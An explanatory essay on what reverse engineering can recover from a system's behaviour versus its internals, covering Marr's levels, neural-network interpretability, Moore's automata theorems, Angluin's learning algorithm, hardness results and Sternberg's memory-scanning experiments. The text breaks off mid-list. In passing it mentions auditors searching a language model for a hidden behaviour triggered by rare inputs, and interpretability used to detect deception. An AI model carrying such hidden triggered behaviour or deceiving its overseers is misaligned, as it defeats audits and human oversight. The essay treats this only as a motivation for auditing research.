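# Inferring how a system works from its behaviour and from its internals: what reverse engineering can and cannot recover

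## Behaviour, mechanism and kinds of access

Reverse engineering means finding out how a system operates by studying the system itself, usually because its design documents are unavailable or never existed. Engineers do it to competitors' products and old software, and experimental psychologists study people in a similar way. Over the past several years, a growing number of researchers have applied it to neural networks, the trained programs behind today's chatbots. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

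An investigator can study a system through its behaviour or its internals. Its behaviour is the outputs it gives to inputs, including their timing or probabilities where someone records them. Its internals are everything inside it that an investigator could record or change, such as states, wiring, or the numbers stored in a network. Either way, the aim is usually to find the mechanism, the causal steps by which the system turns an input into an output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. The practical reason they give for seeking a mechanism is that knowing which parts are responsible for a phenomenon gives an investigator some idea how to change it.

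Two systems can give the same answers and compute them differently. A device that doubles numbers might add each number to itself, shift its binary digits one place to the left, or look the answer up in a table. If all three methods are quick and correct, nobody can tell them apart by their answers. They differ in software architecture, which is how a mechanism divides into parts, what information it stores and the order of its steps.

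### Function, algorithm and physical parts

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision at MIT, set out what is now the standard way to separate such questions. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the first chapter of his book *Vision*, he illustrates it with a supermarket cash register.

The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr points out that these conditions, stated mathematically, define addition and no other operation. A person can know what the register computes and why without knowing anything about the mechanism inside it.

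How the register adds depends on how it represents numbers and what procedure it uses to work on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Adding is easy in Arabic or binary notation and awkward in Roman. For any given notation, several procedures usually give the right total, and one may be faster while another is less affected by small errors in the data. Marr calls this the level of representation and algorithm.

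Then there is the physical device. A child who adds from right to left, carrying a digit when necessary, may be following the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman made out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set. It plays noughts and crosses by the standard algorithm that cannot lose, the same one that many people have programmed on ordinary machines. (An earlier version of the scheme, which Marr and Poggio set out in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with the choice of mechanisms separate from the hardware that realises them.)

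The levels constrain one another only loosely, so settling one may reveal little about the next. Marr thought that people who recorded from neurons had forgotten this. Trying to understand perception from neurons alone, he wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone; one needs aerodynamics first. He was also disappointed in his own early work, because his theory of the cerebellum, even if correct, did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. He remarked too that someone who recorded from single elements of a conventional computer would be unlikely to work out what any of them was doing. Researchers later tried much the same thing on a real microprocessor.

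Marr thought behaviour could provide evidence about a system's algorithm as well as about what it computes. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. Mainly because of perceptual experiments on people, he and Poggio replaced the algorithm in their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but kept their account of what the brain was computing. Response times can also help. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two line drawings showed the same object, and the time to answer rose in a straight line with the angle through which one object had to turn to match the other. This suggests a step-by-step mental rotation, although Marr called that interpretation controversial. Behaviour can even put a lower limit on the complexity of the internals. Poggio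 and Werner Reichardt wrote equations for how a housefly steers by sight, in a form that gave direct information about the least complex wiring that could do the job.

### Neural networks, and why their developers do not know the program

A neural network is a large calculation made of many copies of a small one. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. It then applies a simple function to the total, and the output is called the unit's activation. The function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, the inputs 3 and 4 give a total of 2, so the unit outputs 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give −2, so it outputs 0. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of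 the next. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on examples. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, and only the activations change.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Some of its layers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the position of the current one. The model gives every token in its vocabulary an output score called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

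Developers choose a neural network's layer plan, which sets how many layers it has, how many units and heads are in each, and what connects to what. They do not choose the weights, which come from training. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, compares the trained weights to a compiled program and the layer plan to the machine that runs it. With ordinary software, people write a design document and then source code, which a compiler turns into machine instructions. A network goes straight from a training objective to its weights, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains, so there is no lost design document or source code to recover. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that a model learns in training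 as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

The developers of a trained network hold every weight and can repeat every multiplication, so in a sense they know everything about it, but they may still lack the knowledge that reverse engineering seeks. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, show this by trying to apply Marr's levels to a trained network without any further interpretation. One can then say only that the lists of numbers inside are the representations and that the whole run from input to output is the algorithm. This is correct but uninformative, because it doesn't identify which properties of the input the numbers stand for or which operations the network carries out on them. Those learned representations and operations make up the network's software architecture, in the sense that matters for reverse engineering.

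Reading them off is hard partly because networks use distributed representations, in which many units together represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. Suppose three units represent three animals, with the first and second active for a dog, the second and third for a cat, and the first and third for a horse. The animal can be identified from the pattern but not from any single unit, and someone who recorded only the second unit would find that it responds to dogs and cats. Real networks are harder to interpret than this example. Davies and Khakzar note that even very small networks built for study contain units that respond to several different concepts, and that a model with billions of weights has millions of units, with no accepted way of deciding which to examine closely. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents,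 usually as directions in its activations. A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap, which is called superposition.

### What an investigator can reach

Investigators can have different levels of access to a system. With black-box access, the investigator can only choose inputs and see outputs. A higher level adds recording, which lets the investigator read internal states while the system runs. A still higher level allows interventions, in which the investigator changes something inside the system to see what happens. White-box access means the investigator can both record and change the internals.

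Moving from recording to intervention matters because recordings show only that things vary together. A speedometer needle rises with a car's speed, and someone with excellent recordings but no knowledge of cars might think the needle drives the wheels. Pushing the needle by hand shows that it doesn't, because the car's speed stays the same. Interventions can also be misinterpreted. Cutting a cash register's power supply stops it from adding, even though the power supply doesn't do the arithmetic.

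Papers on auditing AI systems define the kinds of access slightly differently. Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), use "grey-box" for partial access to a network's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities behind its choice of words. Probabilities that come out with the answer are visible from outside, so it is simpler to count them as behaviour. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that uses another firm's model and holds the logs and prompts, but none of the weights. The definitions also disagree about training data. *AI Forensics* includes it in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically leaves it out. Casper and colleagues have a separate category, "outside-the-box" access,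 for information about how developers made and deployed a system. Keeping it separate seems right, because someone who has read the training data may guess what a model learned without reading any of its weights.

Black-box access has some advantages over access to a system's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the weakest form of access but notes that the same tests work whatever is inside the system, that the tester needs little technical skill, and that the results are certain to match the system's behaviour because they are direct observations of it. An explanation of the internals has no such guarantee. Williams and colleagues reject the contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" study. A part of a network has a role only in relation to what the whole network does, so even an investigator with access to every weight has to check claims about parts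 against outputs.

### Two ways to fail

An investigator can fail because the evidence does not determine the answer. A mechanism is identifiable, given some evidence, if no rival in the class under consideration would have produced the same data. The three doubling devices are not identifiable from their answers, however many numbers one gives them. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby made the general point in 1956 that all anyone can learn from a black box is a re-coding of the record of its inputs and outputs. Two different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour are said to show mimicry, and researchers have proved how far mimicry extends for some kinds of system.

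The qualification "in the class under consideration" is important here. Two points on a graph determine a line if it is known to be straight, but many different curves can pass through the same two points. Claims that someone has recovered a mechanism from behaviour usually depend on an assumption of this kind, so it matters where the assumption came from.

Examining a system's internals adds evidence that rules out rival explanations of how it works, but perhaps not all of them. Williams and colleagues doubt that a complex system has a single correct division into parts. They see a division as a tool that is better or worse for a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, and think several can be good at once. If they are right, the question "what is this network's software architecture?" has no unique answer until someone specifies what the answer is for. But a division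 that predicts the wrong result when someone changes a part is wrong for almost any purpose.

The other way to fail is that the evidence does fix the answer and finding it costs too much. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has exactly one code, and anyone can check a guess in a second, but there are ten billion guesses to try. Computer scientists classify such costs by how they grow with the size of the problem:

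- A cost is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, as when doubling the size multiplies the work by four.
- A cost is exponential if each unit of extra size multiplies the work by a constant factor, as each extra dial multiplies the guesses by ten.
- A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-cost method for it would give one for every problem whose proposed answers are quick to check, which most computer scientists think impossible.

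For a problem of size 100, a machine that does a billion steps a second finishes 100² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would take about forty trillion years to finish 2¹⁰⁰ steps. However, NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and particular instances can be easy.

Access can change how much work an investigation takes as well as what evidence is available. If each dial of the lock clicks faintly at its correct digit, a burglar with a stethoscope can set the dials one at a time and needs at most a hundred tries. But studying internals can also require a search, for instance through all the combinations of units that might together carry some item, and this search may take as much work as the one it replaced.

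### Braitenberg's claim

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave the best-known argument that working from behaviour to mechanism is harder than the reverse. His book *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984) describes a series of imaginary carts, each a little more elaborate than the last. In one of the simplest pairs, each cart has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel, and more light on a sensor makes the motor it is wired to run faster.

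In Vehicle 2a, each sensor drives the motor on its own side. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor gets more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp, slowing down as the light fades. Vehicle 2b differs only in that its wires are crossed. The left sensor drives the right wheel, so the cart swings towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex reproduce Braitenberg's mock description of 2a as a "COWARD" and 2b as "AGGRESSIVE".

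Braitenberg argued that watching what such a machine does is easy once one has built it, but that guessing its structure from the outside is much harder. Determining the structure exactly is impossible even in theory, he wrote, because "there are always many different mechanisms with identical behavior". Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a class exercise, quotes him at length. He added that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate its complexity. He called the asymmetry between building and analysing the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", a name that still appears in teaching material such as the notes of Sarah Lawrence College.

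That passage makes two claims, which match the two ways to fail. "Much harder" is about effort, while "impossible in theory" is about identifiability, and how much the second claim rules out depends on what one wants to know. Someone could shine a torch on one sensor of a vehicle at a time, watch which wheel speeds up, and find out within minutes whether the connections are straight or crossed. But they could never learn from outside whether a wire or a small computer imitating a wire carries the signal. The vehicles' behaviour therefore reveals nearly everything about their function and nothing about their parts. The example doesn't settle where a system's algorithm falls between those extremes.

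The downhill direction can also be difficult, because knowing all of a vehicle's wiring does not always bring an understanding of its behaviour. According to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior*, Jeff Yoshimi and his co-author needed 250 pages of mathematics to set out the paths that these carts can take, whereas Braitenberg introduced them in 32. According to the Sussex notes, once the connections are nonlinear, one has to run the vehicle to find out what it will do.

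Braitenberg argued from machines he had invented, which illustrate his claim well but test it only weakly. The eight cases below test the claim on systems produced by other people, by training or by evolution. They also test whether looking inside a system makes it easy to work out how it works, which readers often conclude from Braitenberg although he didn't argue for it. Vehicles 2a and 2b have only two wires each, so anyone who looks inside can see the answer at a glance. The 1970s microprocessor among the eight cases has thousands of transistors, and a large language model has billions of weights.

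## Moore's sealed machines: experiments on an unknown automaton

Braitenberg wrote that exact structure can never be worked out from behaviour. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had already proved a version of this in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. ("Gedanken" is German for "thoughts".) The paper examines what someone can learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. Fields (2012) writes in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that reverse engineering was Moore's main interest.

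Moore's machines are finite-state machines, also called automata. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states and is in one of them at any moment. Each input moves it to a next state, which depends only on the current state and the input, and each state has its own output. One can picture a box with two buttons, marked 0 and 1, and a lamp that is either off (0) or on (1). A table with one row per state then describes the machine completely. Moore's first example, machine A, has four states:

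| State | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q4 | q3 | 0 |
| q2 | q1 | q3 | 0 |
| q3 | q4 | q4 | 0 |
| q4 | q2 | q2 | 1 |

If the machine is in q2, the lamp is off. Pressing 0 moves it to q1, and the lamp stays off. Pressing 0 again moves it to q4, and the lamp comes on. An investigator with black-box access can only press the buttons and watch the lamp. The table and the current state are the machine's internals.

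### Testing can destroy the evidence

Suppose the investigator already has the table for machine A and only wants to know which state the machine started in. If the lamp is on, the machine started in q4. If the lamp is off, it could have started in q1, q2 or q3, and the investigator has to press something to find out which.

Pressing 0 moves q2 to q1 and leaves the lamp off, but it moves both q1 and q3 to q4, where the lamp is on. So if the lamp comes on, the machine started in q1 or q3, and no later test can show which. Pressing 1 first causes the same problem with q1 and q2, because it moves both to q3. Yet some test separates any two of these states. Pressing 0 separates q1 from q2, and pressing 1 separates q1 from q3. The investigator needs both tests, but running either one first destroys information the other would have given. Moore's Theorem 1 is that machines like this exist. He compared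 the result to the uncertainty principle in physics, although nothing about machine A is random.

With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the investigator can solve the problem by pressing 0 on one and 1 on the other. The two lamps together identify the state: the first on and the second off means q1, both off means q2, and both on means q3. Moore called this a multiple experiment, and an experiment on one copy a simple one. The distinction also matters outside automata theory, because an engineer can run the same program twice from the same starting point, but a psychologist can't put a person back into the state they were in before a question.

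### No finite experiment identifies an unknown machine

Theorem 2 drops the assumption that the investigator has the table. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, however many copies of the machine it uses, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a longer experiment would show to be different. Moore concluded that no experiments on a completely unknown machine will "suffice to identify it from among the class of all sequential machines".

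The proof is by construction. The original machine has n states, and the investigator takes k readings of the lamp. The impostor has n(k+1) states, arranged in k+1 layers, each a copy of the original's states. It starts in the bottom layer, and each input moves it to the state the original would have gone to, but one layer up. Once it reaches the top layer, it stays there. Its lamp matches the original's in every layer except the top one, where it is reversed. The first k readings are therefore the same for both machines, and the next one would differ.

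For machine A and a thousand readings, the impostor has 4 × 1,001 = 4,004 states. Building it takes little extra hardware, because the layers are only a counter. Ten on-off switches can count to a thousand, and twenty can count to a million. Real products contain such counters, for instance trial software that stops working after thirty days.

Fields points out that observation can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Researchers can still build a model with only the states they have observed and test it further, but they can't treat it as known to be complete. This seems to me right, and no more than ordinary scientific caution, except that Moore also shows how to construct a different machine that fits the same observations.

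### The reduced form

A second limit is that even an endless experiment from outside cannot distinguish two machines that always behave the same way. Suppose a box has one button and a lamp that switches on or off with each press. The obvious design has two states, off and on. Another design has four states in a ring, with the lamp off, on, off and on in turn. It counts presses in fours, but the extra information never affects the lamp.

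Moore's Theorem 4 applies to machines in which every state can eventually lead to every other. Among all the machines that behave exactly like a given machine of this kind, there is a single one with the fewest states, apart from the names of its states. Moore called it the reduced form.

The reduced form is easy to find from a full table. The method first groups the states by their lamp, then splits any group in which the same input takes two members to different groups, and repeats this until nothing splits. In the ring of four, the "off" states always lead to "on" states and vice versa, so nothing splits and two groups remain. In machine A, the first grouping puts q1, q2 and q3 together. Input 0 separates q2 from the other two and input 1 separates q1 from q3, so the machine is already as small as it can be. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes a history that traces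 this kind of method to work by Huffman in 1954 and Moore in 1956.

So behaviour can at best identify the reduced form. That is enough to predict the box or build a replacement for it, but not to learn its software architecture, because the four-state ring stores something that the two-state box does not. The reduced form also doesn't show what parts the machine has. Four states might be four positions of one dial, or the settings of two separate switches.

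### A limit on size, and the combination lock

The impostor in Theorem 2 always has more states than the original, so an investigator who knows how many states the machine has can rule it out. Moore showed in Theorem 9 that one finite experiment on a single copy is then enough to identify the machine, provided that it is in reduced form and every state can lead to every other.

Such an experiment exists because the investigator can list every possibility and eliminate the wrong ones. For machines the size of A, each of the eight next-state entries can be any of four states and each of the four lamps can be on or off, which makes 4⁸ × 2⁴, or 1,048,576 possible tables. Combining each table with each possible current state gives about four million possibilities. The investigator picks any two that differ in behaviour. For machines this small, some sequence of at most six inputs gives different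 outputs for the two, and trying it eliminates at least one of them. Repeating this leaves the right answer after at most about 25 million inputs, though a better method would need far fewer. But the number of tables grows very quickly with the number of states. With ten states and two buttons there are about 10²³, and a computer that eliminated a billion a second would need about three million years.

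Could a cleverer experiment avoid most of this work? Sometimes, but not always, and Moore showed this with machines that work like combination locks. Here is a lock with two buttons and four states, whose code is 1, 0, 1:

| State | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q1 | q2 | 0 |
| q2 | q3 | q1 | 0 |
| q3 | q1 | q4 | 0 |
| q4 | q1 | q1 | 1 |

Each correct press moves the machine one state closer to q4, and any wrong press sends it back to q1. The lamp comes on only in q4, so it doesn't show progress along the way. With n states the code has n−1 presses, so with m buttons there are mⁿ⁻¹ different locks. Two buttons and four states give 8. Ten buttons and eleven states give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, and this case is the ten-dial lock from the previous section as an automaton.

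Choosing the presses cleverly doesn't help, because each press can begin only one attempt at the code. A sequence that opens every possible lock must therefore contain at least as many presses as there are locks, which takes more than 300 years for the ten-button lock at one press a second. Someone who can read the table needs to look at only eleven rows, noting in each of the first ten which button does not lead back to q1. I can't think of a clearer case for white-box access, although the advantage depends on the internals being available as a table.

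Until someone enters the code, the lock behaves exactly like a box with one state and a lamp that never comes on. An investigator who has tried a billion codes without success and prefers the simplest explanation will wrongly conclude that the box does nothing.

### Angluin's algorithm and its oracle

In 1987 Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, published *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, which gives a way to learn automata without the exhaustive search, as long as the learner gets one extra kind of help. In a membership query, the learner asks what the machine outputs after a particular sequence of inputs, starting from its initial state. The extra help is the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence of inputs on which the proposed machine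 and the real one disagree. Whatever answers the equivalence queries is called an oracle.

The learner keeps a list of input sequences that lead to the states it has found so far, and a list of endings, which are short sequences to try from each of those states. If two input sequences give different outputs after the same ending, they led to different states. If they agree on every ending tried so far, the learner provisionally treats them as leading to the same state. Once it knows where each button leads from each known state, it proposes a machine. Every counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed, so it makes at most n−1 wrong proposals for a machine with n states in its reduced form. The total work is polynomial in n and in the length of the counterexamples.

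On the four-state lock, the learner first presses each button once, sees that the lamp stays off, and proposes a box whose lamp never comes on. The oracle answers that 1, 0, 1 turns it on. The learner adds the endings of that sequence to its list and finds that 1, 0, 1 works from the start, 0, 1 works after a 1, and 1 works after 1, 0. These three states and the one with the lamp on make four, and the learner needs at most 36 membership queries to complete the table. The same steps take about 1,200 queries on the ten-button lock, which has ten billion possible codes.

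But the oracle's first counterexample is the combination itself, and almost all the difficulty of the lock was in finding that one sequence that turns on the lamp. A real black box answers only membership queries. It gives the output for the inputs that someone tries, but it cannot check a proposed description of itself. To answer an equivalence query reliably, one would need to know the machine already, or have tested every sequence on which it might differ from the description.

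The algorithm is still useful when something can serve as the oracle. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that it has many applications in system design and verification. Engineers in those fields often have a specification or model to compare a proposal with, which gives them much more information than black-box access would.

Otherwise, the usual substitute is random testing. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with Leslie Valiant's standard of success, under which the learner only has to be probably and approximately right about randomly drawn inputs. If a proposed machine is wrong on more than one input in a thousand, about 3,000 random tests will expose the error with 95% probability. That guarantee is good enough for many purposes, but it is useless for the lock, because the proposal that the lamp never comes on is wrong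 for only one code in ten billion. A million random codes have one chance in ten thousand of including that code. Reaching 95% confidence would take about thirty billion random tests, more than it would take to try every code in order.

Random testing therefore measures how often a description is wrong, but the investigator may care much more about which inputs it gets wrong. A burglar cares only about the code that opens the lock, and an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour in a language model may similarly care only about the rare inputs that trigger it.

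### When the data are already there

Angluin's learner chooses its own inputs, but often the investigator has only a record of past inputs and outputs and must find a machine that explains it. The natural choice is the smallest machine that fits. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that finding it is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and a proposed answer is quick to check.

A later proof by Zhang, which Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) review in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a different hard problem, which mathematicians usually describe as colouring a graph, into a question about machines. One can think of it as a school timetable. Two exams that share a student can't be in the same slot, and the school wants as few slots as possible. Make one button for each exam and one for each pair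 of exams that share a student. Now write down some data:

- The lamp is on at the start, and pressing any exam's button turns it off.
- For each clashing pair, pressing the first exam's button and then the pair's button turns the lamp on.
- Pressing the second exam's button and then the pair's button leaves it off.

Clashing exams must lead to different states, because the same next button gives different results, but exams that don't clash can share a state. With one state for each slot and one for the start, a machine with K+1 states can fit the data if and only if K slots are enough for the timetable. So a quick method for finding the smallest machine would also give a quick method for finding the timetable with the fewest slots.

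Gold's machines attach outputs to the moves between states, while ordinary automata attach them to the states, so his proof has to be adapted for ordinary automata. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found errors in two published adaptations for automata with two input symbols and supplied a correct one. Dumitru and colleagues have since shown that the problem stays NP-complete when the data are the complete record of one run, with two inputs, two outputs and no restarts. They mention reverse engineering from execution traces as an example.

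Settling for a fairly small machine instead of the smallest doesn't help much. Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a machine whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest machine's, such as its square or cube. But in 1973 Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin gave an efficient method for data that include the machine's response to every sequence up to a sufficient length. For the ten-button lock, collecting such data would mean trying all ten billion codes.

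### Machines that hide a cipher

Gold's result is only about finding the smallest machine. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), showed that finding any program that predicts the box's behaviour is also hard, assuming that certain well-known ciphers are secure.

Their argument starts from public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make up as many messages as she likes and encrypt them. Each encrypted message, paired with its original, is an example of the decryption procedure's input and output. If there were a general method for learning simple procedures from random examples, she could use it to learn decryption. The procedure is simple, since the person with the secret key carries it out easily. So if the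 cipher is secure, there is no such method.

Kearns and Valiant connected ciphers to automata by making decryption simple enough for very limited devices. They included some of the arithmetic in each example, which doesn't weaken the cipher, and asked the learner for only one binary digit of the message. Together with an earlier result of Pitt and Warmuth, this shows that a polynomial-time method for learning automata from random examples would break the RSA cipher, even if the method could give its answer as any fast program and its predictions were only slightly better than coin tosses. The same is true for shallow circuits of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Kearns and Valiant describe these circuits as a form of simplified neural network.

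This is a worst-case result. It means that some small automata are infeasible to infer under some distributions of inputs, but it implies little about the automata in a typical vending machine. It also applies only to observation from outside. The secret key makes the procedure easy to carry out, so someone who opened the device and understood its design could find the key there.

An investigator who can choose inputs as well as see random examples can learn to predict a single automaton efficiently, because Angluin's algorithm can use the random examples in place of the oracle. This holds even for the lock, since predicting that its lamp stays off is almost always right. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) shows that the advantage does not extend much further, assuming that some ciphers remain secure even against an attacker who can have messages of her choice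 decrypted before she sees the one she wants to read. Under that assumption, choosing inputs does not make threshold circuits learnable, or combinations of several automata whose lamp comes on when any one of them would turn it on.

The result about combinations shows how much depends on how a machine divides into parts. Ten automata with ten states each need only a hundred rows of table in total. Running side by side, they can be in as many as ten billion joint states, and the work Angluin's algorithm does grows with the size of the equivalent single machine. An investigator who opened the box would have a hundred rows to read, as long as they could tell where one automaton ended and the next began. If they recorded only the joint state of the whole box, they would need a table of up to ten billion rows.

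## Human memory search: one item at a time or all at once

Moore's machines give only an output for each input. People also take time to answer, and psychologists can measure that time to within a few thousandths of a second. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), Saul Sternberg used response times to infer how people search their short-term memory. Within a few years, other psychologists had shown that a quite different mechanism would produce the same times.

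### Sternberg's experiment

In Sternberg's first experiment, a person saw between one and six different digits, one after another, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The person pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it hadn't, and then tried to recall the whole series in order. Each lever was the correct choice equally often at every series length. Eight undergraduates did 144 test trials each and pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of them, so Sternberg could assume that they remembered the digits he had shown.

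The average response time rose by 37.9 ms for each extra digit, with a standard error of 3.8 ms, on top of a constant 397.2 ms. A straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the averages. In a second experiment, six people kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind through a long block of trials, and the slope was 38.3 ms (standard error 6.1). On average they had already used a set on 120 trials, but this practice hadn't made the search faster.

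Sternberg took the straight line as evidence of a serial process, which compares the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. If each comparison takes 38 ms on average, each extra digit adds 38 ms. The constant covers everything that doesn't depend on the number of digits, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. The search runs at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as people can silently name digits. Both groups reported rehearsing the digits silently, but Sternberg concluded that this was probably a separate process that kept the digits in memory.

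Sternberg also inferred that the search is exhaustive: it continues to the end of the list even after finding a match. Someone who stopped at the match would need three and a half comparisons on average to say "yes" to a list of six, but all six to say "no". The line for "yes" would then rise half as steeply as the line for "no". For lists of two to six digits, the two slopes differed by only 3.1 ms, which is less than the standard error of the difference. He pointed out that an exhaustive search could be efficient if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan.

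The alternative was a parallel process, which starts all the comparisons at once. If the comparisons varied independently in duration and the person waited for the slowest, longer lists would still take longer, because the slowest of six comparisons is usually slower than the slowest of two. But there is an upper limit on how fast this delay can grow with the length of the list, and the times for Sternberg's "no" responses grew faster than that. So he ruled out parallel comparisons whose times are independent of one another.

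The recall at the end of each trial in the first experiment may matter more than it seemed. *Effect of a simple experimental control* (2023) compares people who had to recall the digits with people who didn't. The people who had to recall them were consistently slower, and their "yes" curve had a different shape. Performance on the task was related to memory span only in the group that recalled the digits. Sternberg's two experiments gave nearly the same slope even though only the first required recall, but the 2023 result suggests that the curves he interpreted depend partly on what else people have to do.

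### Two mechanisms with the same times

Sternberg's argument leaves out parallel comparisons that share a limited resource and so each run more slowly as their number grows. Several psychologists soon noticed this. The mathematical psychologist James Townsend traces the history in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), starting with a 1969 parallel model of this kind by Atkinson, Holmgren and Juola. Townsend showed in 1971 and 1972 that serial and parallel models could each reproduce the straight line predicted by the other. In 1976 and 1977 he and Vorberg proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models were equivalent.

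The simplest case uses exponential durations. A duration is exponential if the chance that it ends in the next instant is the same however long it has already lasted, as with the time a radioactive atom takes to decay. If it ends at rate u, its average length is 1/u. A comparison that averages 38 ms has a rate of 1/38 per millisecond. While it is running, it has about one chance in 38 of finishing in the next millisecond.

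Suppose a serial process compares the items in random order, and each comparison takes an exponentially distributed time with rate u. The times between completions are then independent exponentials with rate u, and every remaining item is equally likely to finish next.

Now suppose a parallel process works on all the remaining items at once and divides a fixed capacity equally among them. With k items left, each finishes at rate u/k. These rates add up to u, so the wait for the next completion is exponential with rate u, whatever k is, and each remaining item is equally likely to be the one that finishes. Because the durations are exponential, the time already spent on the unfinished items doesn't affect how much longer they will take. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining k−1 items, and so on until all are finished.

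The two processes give the same probability to every possible order of finishing and every possible set of completion times. For three digits at 38 ms, the rates per millisecond are:

| Digits left | Serial process | Parallel process with shared capacity | Average wait for the next completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one digit at 1/38 | three digits at 1/114 each | 38 ms |
| 2 | one digit at 1/38 | two digits at 1/76 each | 38 ms |
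| 1 | one digit at 1/38 | one digit at 1/38 | 38 ms |

Either process takes 114 ms on average to finish all three comparisons and has a 49% chance of finishing within 100 ms. With six digits, both take 228 ms on average. If the parallel comparisons each ran at the full rate instead of sharing capacity, three would take about 70 ms and six about 93 ms. Sternberg's data could rule out that flattening curve, but not the parallel process that shares its capacity.

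Running more trials wouldn't distinguish the serial process from the parallel one, and neither would recording exactly when each comparison finished, because those times have the same probabilities in both. The processes differ only in what is happening to the items whose comparisons haven't finished yet. Townsend stresses that the equivalence is between mathematical descriptions, and that a parallel machine made of gears or neurons still works differently from a serial one.

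Some researchers kept the serial explanation because it seemed simpler, but Townsend replied that it isn't always. In some tasks, practice makes the line relating response time to the number of items nearly flat, as if people had become able to handle any number of items at once. A parallel process needs only extra capacity to do this, while a serial process has to become a different kind of process. He also warned that if researchers call such processes serial by convention, they soon come to accept it as fact. On his account, a flat line can be strong evidence of parallel processing under certain conditions, but a rising line shows only that capacity is limited.

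Two decades later, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They list three other properties that researchers have often confused with the serial–parallel question: when the search stops, whether the items' processing times depend on one another, and how capacity changes with load. In Sternberg's data, the confusion arises because adding a digit to the list also increases the load.

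### Pictures or sentences in the head

Townsend's proof exchanges one process for another. John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that the stored information can be exchanged too. Psychologists at the time disagreed about what underlies mental images. Some thought the mind stores something like a picture, while others, including Anderson and Zenon Pylyshyn, thought it stores propositions, which are abstract statements like those a sentence expresses. Anderson concluded that behaviour could not settle the matter.

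He divided any theory of this kind into a code for representing things and three operations:

- Encoding, E, turns what a person sees into an internal representation.
- Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another.
- Decoding, D, turns an internal representation into a response.

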